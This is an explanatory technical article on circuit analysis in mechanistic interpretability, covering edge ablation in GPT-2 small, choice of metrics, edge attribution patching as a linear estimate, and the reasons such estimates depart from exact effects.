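# Linear estimates of edge effects in neural network circuits, and the error they leave

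## Edges, ablation and the exact effect

Circuit analysis is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network has learned. Researchers treat the network as a graph, with its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and look for the small subgraph, called a circuit, that produces a particular behaviour. To find out whether an edge belongs to the circuit, they can ablate it (replace the value it carries with another), run the network again and measure how much the output changes. This gives the exact effect but takes one run per edge. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of edges, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. The effect being estimated depends on how they define the graph, what value they substitute for the edge's and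 which output measure they use.

### The residual stream and its edges

Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a transformer with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, while MLPs process each position on its own.

The residual stream connects these components. It is a vector at each token position that holds a running sum, starting with an embedding of the token plus an embedding of its position. In the notation of *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), attention layer *i* reads the stream $x_i$, the outputs of its heads add up to $y_i$, and the stream becomes $x_i + y_i$. MLPs add their outputs in the same way. After the last layer, a normalisation step and a matrix multiplication turn the stream into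 logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Because components only ever add to the stream, the input to any component *v* is a plain sum:

$$r_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} z_u$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of component *u*, and the embedding counts as the first *u*. Component *v* normalises this sum before using it. Each term in the sum is an edge, *u → v*, so every component has an edge to every later one, including from the first layer to the last, even though the code passes only a single total from layer to layer.

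*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes in GPT-2 small: 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the token input and the logits. A head uses what it reads as a query and a key, which determine where it attends, and as a value, which determines what it copies. The usual graph treats these as three separate inputs. If layers are numbered from 0, a head in layer ℓ has 1 + 13ℓ nodes before it, and each of them feeds all three inputs. Summing over the network gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits, for a total of 32,491.

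Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report 32,923 edges for the same model. That is 432 more, or three per head, so they probably also count the link from each of a head's three inputs to the head itself. Counting these links also gives the 305 edges they report for a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The figure of roughly 32,000 depends on the conventional level of detail as well as on the model. Without the split into queries, keys and values, GPT-2 small would have only 11,611 edges, and a graph of single neurons or of separate token positions would have far more.

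### Ablating a node, an edge or a path

A small example from Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, makes the differences visible. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The output of $f_0$ occurs twice, once in the input to $f_1$ and once in the final sum. Ablating the node $f_0$ replaces both occurrences, while ablating the edge $f_0 \to f_1$ replaces only the one in the input to $f_1$ and leaves the direct contribution to the final sum unchanged.

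In a deeper network an edge lies on many paths. Ablating *u → v* changes the output of *v*, and that change spreads to everything downstream. Ablating a path confines the change to a single chain from input to output. To do this, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues rewrite the graph so that every path has its own copy of the input, then alter one copy. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider the approach often intractable. The name "path patching" also covers a slightly looser method. When Wang and colleagues introduced it, they altered what one attention head sends to a chosen set of receivers, directly or through MLPs but not through other heads. These paths together need not match a single edge in a graph that has MLPs as nodes.

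Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that intervening on the connections between components distinguishes two arrangements that look identical when one ablates whole components. In the first, component A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B only reads A and boosts or cancels its signal. Miller and colleagues also note that two components can matter a great deal while the edge between them does nothing.

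### What to put in the edge's place

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. A corrupted prompt, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", keeps the sentence structure but uses three different names, so no single continuation is clearly correct. Every name in the dataset is one token long, so the two prompts line up position by position.

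Activation patching means running the model on the clean prompt while overwriting one activation with its value from the corrupted run. When used as an ablation, it is called resample or counterfactual ablation. It removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Both runs contain the information that this is an English sentence about a shop and that a name should come next, so patching leaves that information in place. Changing the corrupted prompt therefore changes what patching tests. If the corrupted prompt keeps Mary and John but has Mary hand over the drink, a name still occurs twice, so patching will miss components that only detect the repetition.

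Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues average over prompts with three different names, because a name always occurs twice in the IOI prompts and an average over those would preserve the repetition that the model needs to detect. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It is the easiest to apply, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may rely on an activation's average value as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy. A fourth option, adding random noise to the embeddings, can also push the model well outside its normal range of activations.

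These choices can change which edges count as important. Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer that a program called Tracr compiled from code, so its algorithm is known. At each position, the model reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The model uses one edge only to get each token's position, which is the same in every prompt. Resample ablation therefore preserves the information the model needs and has no effect, while zero ablation removes it and the model fails. Both effects are measured exactly, but they differ because the two ablations remove different information.

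### The exact effect

Let *x* be the clean prompt, *x′* the corrupted one, and *m* the metric, a single number that one reads from the output. The exact effect of the edge *u → v* is

$$\Delta_{u \to v} = m\big(x;\; r_v \leftarrow r_v - z_u(x) + z_u(x')\big) - m(x)$$

The arrow marks the intervention, which replaces *u*'s clean contribution to *v*'s input sum with the corrupted one. The network computes as normal from *v* onwards, and all other nodes that take input from *u* still receive $z_u(x)$. Zero ablation uses zero in place of $z_u(x')$, and mean ablation uses the average.

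1. Run the model on *x′* and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on *x* and record *m*.
3. Run it on *x* again with the one edge altered, and subtract.

Researchers then average the effect over many prompt pairs. Averaging can hide effects of opposite sign, since an edge that raises the metric by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take absolute values before averaging for their main measure. They consider the signed average useful when the prompts come in mirrored versions, because irrelevant biases in the model, such as a preference for common words, then cancel.

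The formula patches corrupted values into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. Denoising patches clean values into a corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour. The two methods can give different results. If the output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, noising only one has no effect.

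The second case occurs in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found attention heads that copy the correct name to the output and "backup" heads that take over only when the regular ones are ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such compensation restored about 70% of the lost contribution. An exact effect includes any compensation by the rest of the network, so a small value does not prove that the edge was unused.

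Two other tasks recur alongside IOI. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small is given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should assign higher probability to endings above 17. In the corrupted prompts, the start year ends in 01. In Docstring, a four-layer model without MLPs must predict the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. The corrupted prompts use random parameter names.

### Choosing the metric

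For IOI the usual metric is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A change that raises both logits equally cancels, so the metric separates which name the model favours from whether it outputs a name at all. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, apart from the final normalisation. Its weakness is that it can rise because the logit of the wrong name fell. In a denoising experiment, where the corrupted run may strongly favour the wrong name, a patch that simply damages the model can therefore look like a recovery.

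The log-probability of the correct answer behaves similarly until that answer becomes the model's top guess. After that it barely moves, however much more confident the model gets. Plain probability is worse for assigning credit to individual edges. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

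KL divergence instead measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the original model's. It needs no list of right and wrong answers, and it registers any deviation, including an improvement. This matters because some heads in the IOI circuit consistently push against the correct name. Conmy and colleagues never recovered these heads when optimising for logit difference, and recovered them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

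Conmy and colleagues also compared the two metrics by how well an automated search recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On IOI, the search scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with logit difference. On Greater-Than, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with that task's own metric, a difference in probabilities. These scores are only a rough guide because, as Conmy and colleagues admit, the hand-found circuits are themselves incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda nonetheless trust logit difference the most, and it has a clear advantage for measuring the effect of a single edge. KL divergence is zero for the intact model and can only go up, so it gives the size of an effect but not whether the edge helped or hindered. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) found that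 varying the metric or the corruption could lead to disparate results about which components matter, so an edge's measured effect means little unless both are specified.

### The cost of measuring every edge

With 32,491 edges, one prompt pair requires 32,493 forward passes, one for the clean run, one for the corrupted run and one for each altered edge. Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts for IOI, which would require about 1.6 million passes, although a computer can process many prompts in parallel. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. A model of the same design with 80 layers of 64 heads would have about 40 million edges, and each pass would take far more computation.

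Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each node, it ablates the incoming edges one at a time, running the model after each ablation to check how much the KL divergence from the full model has grown. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it restores it. ACDC therefore measures each edge's effect in a network that has already lost many others, not the effect $\Delta_{u \to v}$ in the intact network. The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the edges.

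The search needs fewer runs than there are edges, because a component that has lost all its outgoing edges can no longer affect the output, so the edges into it need no test. It can still take thousands of runs. Khadka, who ran ACDC on GPT-2 small for versions of all three tasks, needed 4,383 forward passes for Greater-Than, 11,918 for IOI and 19,940 for Docstring. The IOI circuit had 211 edges, so the great majority of those runs tested edges that turned out not to matter. In Conmy and colleagues' experiments, a run on the coarser graph, without separate queries, keys and values, took 8 minutes on an A100 graphics processor. Larger runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours, and the search has to be repeated for every new behaviour. By contrast, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that attribution patching takes two forward passes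 and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients.

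## Computing a linear estimate for every edge

Attribution patching predicts the effect of altering an edge without running the model with that edge altered. It takes the gradient of the metric, which is the rate at which the metric changes as a component's input shifts, and multiplies it by the shift an ablation would cause in that input. Nanda describes the method, which came out of a project at Anthropic in early 2022, in *Attribution Patching*. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces the underlying approximation to earlier papers by Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017). Nanda mostly scored whole components but also gave a version for edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) turned that version into an algorithm for finding circuits, edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores every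 edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

### From a Taylor expansion to the edge formula

Take one clean prompt *x* and one corrupted prompt *x′*. Let $F_v(r)$ be the value of the metric when component *v* receives the input *r* and everything that does not depend on *v* stays as it was in the clean run. For an attention head, *v* stands for one of its three inputs (query, key or value). Ablating the edge from *u* shifts the input to *v* by the change in *u*'s output:

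$$\delta_u = z_u(x') - z_u(x)$$

The exact effect $\Delta_{u \to v}$ is then $F_v(r_v + \delta_u) - F_v(r_v)$.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point by a straight line with the same value and slope at that point. At the clean input $r_v$ it gives

$$F_v(r_v + \delta_u) \approx F_v(r_v) + \delta_u^\top \nabla F_v(r_v)$$

Subtracting $F_v(r_v)$, which is just $m(x)$, leaves the linear estimate:

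$$\hat\Delta_{u \to v} = \big(z_u(x') - z_u(x)\big)^\top \nabla_{r_v} m(x)$$

The first factor is the change in the upstream component's output, and the second is the gradient of the metric at the downstream component's input. In GPT-2 small, each is a list of 768 numbers per token position. The estimate is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. A large change in *u*'s output can score near zero if it points in a direction that barely affects the metric through *v*, so a small change along the gradient can score higher. A negative estimate predicts that ablating the edge will lower the metric.

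Like the exact effect, the gradient covers every route from *v* to the output, including routes through later components, but it must leave out routes that bypass *v*. Nanda suggests imagining that *v* reads its own copy of the residual stream while everything else reads the original, and differentiating with respect to that copy. The ordinary gradient with respect to the residual stream at *v*'s layer would be wrong because it also includes the stream's influence through all the other components that read it.

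Nanda's code gets the right gradient indirectly. A head computes its key by multiplying the normalised stream by a weight matrix, so he takes the gradient at the key, which the software already provides, and multiplies it back through the same matrix. He treats the scaling factor in the normalisation step as a constant, which changes the estimate for some patches. Normalisation removes the overall size of the stream, so stretching the stream without turning it doesn't change what *v* receives, but with a constant factor the estimated effect can be nonzero. The gradients with and without the constant factor agree for changes at right angles to the stream. Nanda guesses that the difference is minor when the patch is a small part of the stream, since unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, and serious when the patch is the whole stream. Two programs that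 both implement the edge formula can therefore give slightly different scores.

### Two forward passes and one backward pass

The procedure for one prompt pair is short:

1. Run the model on *x′* and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on *x*, store the outputs again and record *m*.
3. Run backward from *m* and store the gradient at every component's input.
4. For each edge *u → v*, take the difference between the two stored outputs of *u* and form its dot product with the stored gradient at *v*.

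Only the first three steps run the model, regardless of the number of edges. Syed and colleagues explain why, using the edge from the first head in layer 0 to the query input of the first head in layer 1 as an example. The input to *v* is a plain sum, so changing what one edge carries changes that input by the same amount. The gradient with respect to the edge therefore equals the gradient with respect to *v*'s input, and all edges into the same input share one gradient. GPT-2 small has three inputs for each of its 144 heads, one for each of its 12 MLPs and one for the logits, so 445 gradients are enough for its 32,491 edges.

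Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, produces all 445 in one pass from the metric back to the embedding. At each component, it adds up the gradients at the inputs that receive the component's output, then multiplies the total by the component's derivative to get the gradient at its input. Attribution patching stores these gradients, which training normally discards after using them to update the weights.

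The same sweep works for every edge because all the derivatives are taken on the same unaltered clean run. In activation patching, each intervention changes the downstream activations, so the model has to recompute them each time.

The fourth step multiplies two matrices. In GPT-2 small, one holds the output changes of the 157 components that can send a signal, and the other holds the 445 gradients. Their product has 69,865 entries at each position, of which 32,491 correspond to real edges. The rest pair a component with an input that comes before it or in parallel with it.

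Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes roughly as much compute as four forward passes. For GPT-2 XL, he estimates that this is 30,000 times less compute than patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt. By the same reckoning, scoring every edge of GPT-2 small takes about 8,000 times less compute than ablating each one, leaving aside the matrix multiplication. The saving grows when the model is divided into smaller components, such as neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, treating each position separately.

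Memory can still limit model size. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used models of 2 to 8 billion parameters because they considered these the largest that circuit-finding techniques could then handle, given the memory and compute required. Their method was a variant of EAP that takes several gradients per prompt pair.

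The signed estimates for all the edges out of *u* sum to the linear estimate for ablating *u* itself, because the gradient at *u*'s output is the sum of the gradients at the inputs it feeds into. Comparing this sum with a directly computed estimate for *u* is a useful check for mistakes, provided the code treats normalisation the same way for both. Because edge estimates can cancel in the sum, a component can score close to zero while some of its edges have large scores of opposite sign, for instance when it raises the metric directly and lowers it through a later head.

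### A gate on every edge

The same estimate has a second form that makes its geometry easier to see. To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues feed each component the current outputs of earlier components along edges inside the circuit and the corrupted outputs along all other edges. An edge is either in or out. Replacing that choice with a gate $g_{uv}$, a number from 0 to 1, gives

$$r_v(g) = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \Big[ g_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - g_{uv})\, z_u(x') \Big]$$

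Here $z_u$ is the output that *u* produces in the current run. With all gates at 1, the model computes its clean output, and with all gates at 0 it computes its corrupted output. Ablating one edge means closing its gate while the rest stay open. The derivative of the metric with respect to one gate, with all gates at 1, is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial g_{uv}} = \big(z_u(x) - z_u(x')\big)^\top \nabla_{r_v} m(x) = -\hat\Delta_{u \to v}$$

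The minus sign appears because ablation lowers the gate from 1 to 0, so the derivative is the predicted fall in the metric when the gate closes. A program could get the same scores as the edge formula by attaching a gate to every edge, setting them all to 1 and computing the gradient with respect to the gates.

Whatever an edge carries, its gate travels the same distance of 1, so the metric traces a curve over the interval from 0 to 1. The exact effect is the difference in height between the two ends of the curve. The linear estimate takes the slope at one end and assumes that it holds all the way across. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

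$$\Delta_{u \to v} = -\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial g_{uv}}\, dg_{uv}$$

so the exact effect depends on the average slope along the curve, and the estimate uses the slope at a single point.

A network with only two edges is enough to show how far apart these can be. Suppose that both edges lead into the same component, that each carries 1.5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and that the component applies the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. If the metric is the component's output and the gates are *a* and *b*, then

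$$m(a, b) = \tanh(1.5a + 1.5b)$$

With both gates open, the metric is tanh(3), or 0.9951. Closing *a* reduces it to tanh(1.5), or 0.9051, so removing one edge lowers the metric by 0.0899. The derivative with respect to *a* is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} = 1.5\,\big(1 - \tanh^2(1.5a + 1.5b)\big)$$

and with both gates open it equals 0.0148, about a sixth of the true fall. The edge formula gives the same number: the edge's value changes by −1.5, the gradient at the component's input is 0.00987, and their product is −0.0148. With *a* closed and *b* open, the derivative is 0.271, about three times the true fall. The two edges are interchangeable, so *b* has the same values.

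### Where to take the gradient

Syed and colleagues take the gradient in the clean run and multiply it by the corrupted output minus the clean one. Nanda's original formula takes the gradient in the corrupted run and multiplies it by the clean activation minus the corrupted one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also introduces the method as a linearisation around a corrupted activation. Both formulas are correct first-order expansions, but they approximate different exact effects. The clean-run formula estimates the effect of corrupting one edge in a clean run (noising), and the corrupted-run formula estimates the effect of restoring one edge to its clean value in a corrupted run (denoising).

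The corrupted run changes every edge at once, so these two gradients are not the slopes at the two ends of one edge's curve. In the tanh example, the noising curve for *a* ends where *a* is closed and *b* is still open, whereas both are closed in the corrupted run.

| Gradient at | Gates (*a*, *b*) | Predicted size of effect | Exact size of effect | Passes to get this gradient for all edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
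| Full network | (1, 1) | 0.0148 | 0.0899, for closing *a* | One forward, one backward |
| Edge *a* ablated | (0, 1) | 0.271 | 0.0899, for reopening *a* | One forward and one backward per edge |
| Both edges ablated | (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.905, for opening *a* alone | One forward, one backward |

The slope at the ablated end belongs to a different network state for each edge, so computing it for every edge would require at least as many runs as measuring the exact effects. The gradient from the corrupted run takes little compute, but using it to predict the effect of removing *a* from the full network would give 1.5, when the exact effect is 0.0899. If a study measures exact effects by noising, the matching linear estimate has to come from the clean run.

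The values that replace the clean ones are much less restricted than the expansion point. They enter only through the difference $\delta_u$, so researchers can use zeros, averages or the activations from any aligned prompt. Nanda notes that only the run used to compute the gradient needs to be sensible. For zero ablation, the estimate is minus the clean output times the gradient, which requires no corrupted run. One backward pass on the clean prompt is enough to compare zero ablation, mean ablation and any number of corrupted prompts, because only $\delta_u$ changes.

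When the replacement comes from a second prompt, each position in one prompt has to correspond to a position in the other. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that such prompt pairs are task-specific, hard to construct and can make the resulting circuit depend on how the prompts are worded. They propose scoring components from gradients across paraphrases of the same prompt, without a corrupted version. Their objection also applies to exact activation patching, which uses the same pairs.

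### From estimates to a circuit

Each edge now has one signed number per prompt pair and token position. EAP combines these numbers to produce a single ranking of edges, and the order of the operations can change that ranking.

The edges in the usual graph do not distinguish between positions, so an implementation normally sums the estimates over all positions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this, using the log-probability of the correct answer as the metric. The sum is the right linear estimate for ablating the edge at every position at once, but estimates with opposite signs can cancel. An edge with an estimate of +0.5 at one position and −0.5 at another scores zero, although it may be doing two distinct jobs. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) criticise existing methods for assuming that circuits are the same at every position.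 Keeping the positions separate requires no further passes, since the per-position values are computed before the sum. Averaging those values over many prompts, however, requires knowing which positions in different prompts play the same role.

The next choice is whether to average the estimates over prompt pairs before or after taking absolute values. Suppose the estimate for an edge is +0.3 on half the pairs and −0.1 on the other half. Averaging first gives 0.1, and taking absolute values first gives 0.2. Syed and colleagues take absolute values first, and Kramár and colleagues follow them, to reduce cancellation between positive and negative estimates. But Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, so their score can exceed that contribution even if the linear estimate is perfect on every pair. Taking absolute values first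 also raises the rank of an edge whose effect fluctuates around zero for reasons unrelated to the task.

Either way, each pair's output difference must be multiplied by that pair's own gradient before averaging. Multiplying the averages instead would ignore how the difference and the gradient vary together. If an edge carries a large change only on the prompts where the metric is sensitive to it, for example, the product of the averages would be too small.

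Discarding the sign also affects which edges the circuit includes. In Syed and colleagues' results for the IOI circuit, the heads that copy the correct name to the output have mostly negative scores, because ablating their edges lowers the logit difference. The heads that push against the correct name have mostly positive scores, so a ranking of only the edges whose removal hurts performance would omit them. Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute value because they want the circuit to account fully for the model's behaviour, including the parts that make it worse at the task. Their faithfulness measure is 0 for the fully corrupted model's performance and 1 for the intact model's, and a score above 1 suggests that the circuit lacks some of the edges that work against the answer.

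The sign is still worth storing because it distinguishes edges that support the answer from edges that oppose it, and because the sums over positions and over a component's edges hold only for signed estimates.

The last step is to sort the scores and keep the top *k* edges. Syed and colleagues report results for all values of *k*. Hanna and colleagues use 500 examples per task and look for the smallest number of edges that gives a faithfulness of at least 85%. The ranking does not guarantee that the chosen edges connect to each other. If the circuit includes the edge *u → v* but none of the edges into *u*, then *u* receives only corrupted inputs and produces its corrupted output, so keeping the edge has no effect.

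### Metrics with a zero gradient

EAP in its basic form does not work with KL divergence, the metric with which Conmy and colleagues' search best recovered the IOI and Greater-Than circuits. KL divergence is zero for the unablated model and cannot be negative, so the clean run is a minimum, where the gradient of a smooth function is zero. Syed and colleagues point out that every edge therefore gets a score of zero.

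The same result follows directly from the formula for the gradient. If the unablated model gives token *i* the probability $p_i$ and the altered model gives it $q_i$, the derivative of KL(*p* ‖ *q*) with respect to the altered model's logit for that token is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}{\partial\, \text{logit}_i} = q_i - p_i$$

Before any ablation, $q_i = p_i$ for every token, and every gradient that backpropagation computes is zero. A linear estimate at the clean run is therefore zero for every edge, and the remainder is the entire effect. Averaging over more prompts does not help, because the estimate is zero on each one. ACDC avoids the problem because it makes real ablations, which move $q$ away from $p$ by a finite amount.

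The same problem affects every smooth metric that measures distance from the intact model, such as the squared change in the logit difference. Accuracy also fails, but because it stays constant until the model's top answer changes and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Hanna and colleagues therefore ask for a continuous metric. Syed and colleagues use each task's own metric, such as the logit difference for IOI. The logit difference can move in either direction from its clean value, so it usually has a nonzero slope there.

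KL divergence becomes usable if one takes the gradient in the corrupted run, where *q* differs from *p* and the scores are no longer all zero, although they then estimate the effects of denoising. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path between the two runs and so also includes points where the slope is not zero.

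### When the estimate is exact

Zhang and Wang write the remainder as the sum of two parts:

$$\Delta_{u \to v} - \hat\Delta_{u \to v} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta_u^\top H \delta_u + \Phi(\delta_u)$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to *v*'s input. The first part is the quadratic term, and Φ, the cubic remainder, contains everything of higher order. The estimate is exact when the two parts add up to zero. They do whenever the metric changes linearly as *v*'s input moves from its clean value to its ablated one. Curvature in other directions causes no error for this edge.

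If an edge carries the same value in both runs, $\delta_u$ is zero, and so are the estimate and the exact effect. In a language model such as GPT-2, this holds at every position before the first token that differs between the prompts, because later tokens cannot influence earlier positions.

For an edge from *u* into the logits, the linear estimate is exact if the final normalisation factor is held fixed. The logit difference is then linear in the residual stream, so the edge's effect is the change in *u*'s output along the fixed direction that separates the two names. Nanda identifies this calculation with direct logit attribution, an established way of measuring what each component contributes to the output. With the real normalisation, the estimate is only approximate. Of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, 157 go into the logits.

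Ablating an edge into a head's value input leaves the head's attention pattern unchanged. With a fixed pattern, the head's output is linear in the values it copies, apart from normalisation. But that output goes on to later heads and MLPs, which are not linear. Nanda therefore suggests freezing all attention patterns at their existing values, which makes every head linear. In a model without MLPs, if the normalisation factors were also frozen and the metric were linear, all the remaining estimates would be exact. These estimates would describe the frozen model, so they would omit any effect an edge has by changing where a head attends.

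An estimate can also be right by coincidence when the response is far from linear. If the curve falls faster than its initial slope at first and more slowly later, the two deviations can cancel. So agreement on one edge and one prompt pair is weak evidence that the network is linear in that region. In the two-edge example, the tanh causes all of the estimate's error. If the metric were the tanh's input, 1.5*a* + 1.5*b*, the slope would be 1.5 at every setting of the gates, and removing one edge would lower the metric by exactly 1.5.

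## Why the estimate departs from the exact effect

A transformer has several sources of curvature that can cause the same kind of error as the tanh: the softmax in each attention head, the activation function in each MLP, the normalisation before each component, and the products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values. The estimate for an edge can be wrong in three ways. It can be close to zero when the exact effect is large, which is a false negative. It can have the right sign but be too large, which is an overestimate. It can also have the wrong sign, so that an edge that supports the answer appears to work against it.

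How much each error matters depends on how researchers use the estimates. Kramár and colleagues rank components by their estimated effects, then measure the actual effects by patching from the top of the list down. An overestimate then leads to one unnecessary run, but a false negative goes unnoticed unless they patch every component. They therefore studied false negatives and did not assess how common overestimates are. Plain EAP does not check its estimates by patching, so an overestimated edge can go straight into the circuit. A wrong sign matters when researchers select edges by sign or add estimates together.

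### Saturated attention

An attention head gives every token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and let *d* be the first token's score minus the second's. The weight on the first token is then

$$\sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

and its slope is σ(*d*)(1 − σ(*d*)). The curve is steepest at *d* = 0, where the slope is 0.25, and almost flat once one token has nearly all the weight. Kramár and colleagues note that the same S-shape applies with more tokens, provided that only one key changes.

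| *d* in the clean run | *d* after ablation | Estimated change in weight | Exact change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | −0.017 | −0.729 |
| 6 | 5 | −0.002 | −0.004 |
| 0 | −6 | −1.5 | −0.498 |

At *d* = 6 the first token has 99.75% of the weight. An ablation that takes *d* to −1 moves most of the attention to the other token, but the slope at the starting point is only 0.0025. If attending to the first token adds 2 to the logit difference and attending to the second adds nothing, the logit difference falls by 1.46, while the estimate predicts a fall of only 0.03. Saturation causes little error when the ablation is small enough to leave the head on the flat part of the curve, as in the move from 6 to 5. The move from 0 to −6 gives an overestimate, because it starts where the curve is steepest and ends where it is flat. The estimate predicts that the first token's weight will change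 by −1.5, which would take it to −1, but weights can't be negative.

The curve is just as flat at the bottom. If a head gives a token almost no attention in the clean run, an edge can therefore score near zero even though ablating it would make the head attend to that token.

Kramár and colleagues found saturation errors in the open language model Pythia-12B. The clean prompt named the city Barcelona and asked for its country, and the corrupted prompt used Beijing instead. They ranked each attention component by its exact effect and by its estimate. Many of the false negatives, the components that the estimate ranked far too low, were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed an attention weight. They then recomputed the softmax exactly for each patched query and key, and linearised only the later steps. This removed many of the false negatives, which is good evidence that the softmax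 caused them, since the rest of the calculation stayed the same.

This failure mostly occurs for edges into query and key inputs, although the effect of an edge into a value input may still pass through a saturated softmax in a later layer.

### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly, by adding to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later components do. Suppose that ablating an edge into *v* changes the metric by +1.00 through *v*'s direct route and by −0.90 through the later components that read *v*. The two parts nearly cancel, so the exact effect is +0.10. If the linear estimate is correct for the direct part but overestimates the size of the indirect part by 10%, at −0.99, the total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value. If it underestimates the indirect part by 10%, the total is +0.19, almost double the true value. If it overestimates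 the indirect part by 25%, the total is −0.125, which has the wrong sign.

Ordinary inaccuracies in the GELU activation function or the softmax are enough to cause this, even if neither part is badly wrong on its own. The absolute error in the example is at most 0.225, but in a network with tens of thousands of edges, most of which have very little effect, an effect of 0.10 may be enough to put an edge near the top of the ranking.

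Kramár and colleagues looked for this pattern among neurons in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt by dividing the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that the indirect effect cancels much of the direct one. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The three worst false negatives that their remedy for cancellation corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of less than 10% in the indirect effect can bring the estimate to zero. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so its error must have another cause, such as two indirect routes that cancel each other. These results show that the problem occurs, but three neurons on one prompt pair are too few to estimate how often.

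Near-cancellation also depends heavily on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that averaging over many prompt pairs reduced the benefit of correcting for it, because a component whose routes nearly cancel on one pair usually has a clearer effect on others.

Scoring edges separately prevents the effects of a component's edges from cancelling each other, but the score for a single edge *u → v* still combines the effects along every route from *v* onwards, and those can cancel.

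### Attention that moves to similar tokens

When one token is removed from a head's attention, the softmax gives its weight to the remaining tokens. If these carry the same information, the head's output barely changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. In their example, a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing either of the first two tokens shifts all the weight to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are removed.

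They derive the gradient that produces this result. If token *j* has score $a_j$ and weight $s_j$, and $g_j$ is the rate at which the metric rises with that weight, then

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

When one token has almost all the weight, each product $s_j s_k$ is tiny, which is the saturation problem again. With redistribution, the weights can be substantial, but the differences $g_j - g_k$ are close to zero. Raising token *j*'s score then increases its contribution and decreases the others' combined contribution by nearly the same amount.

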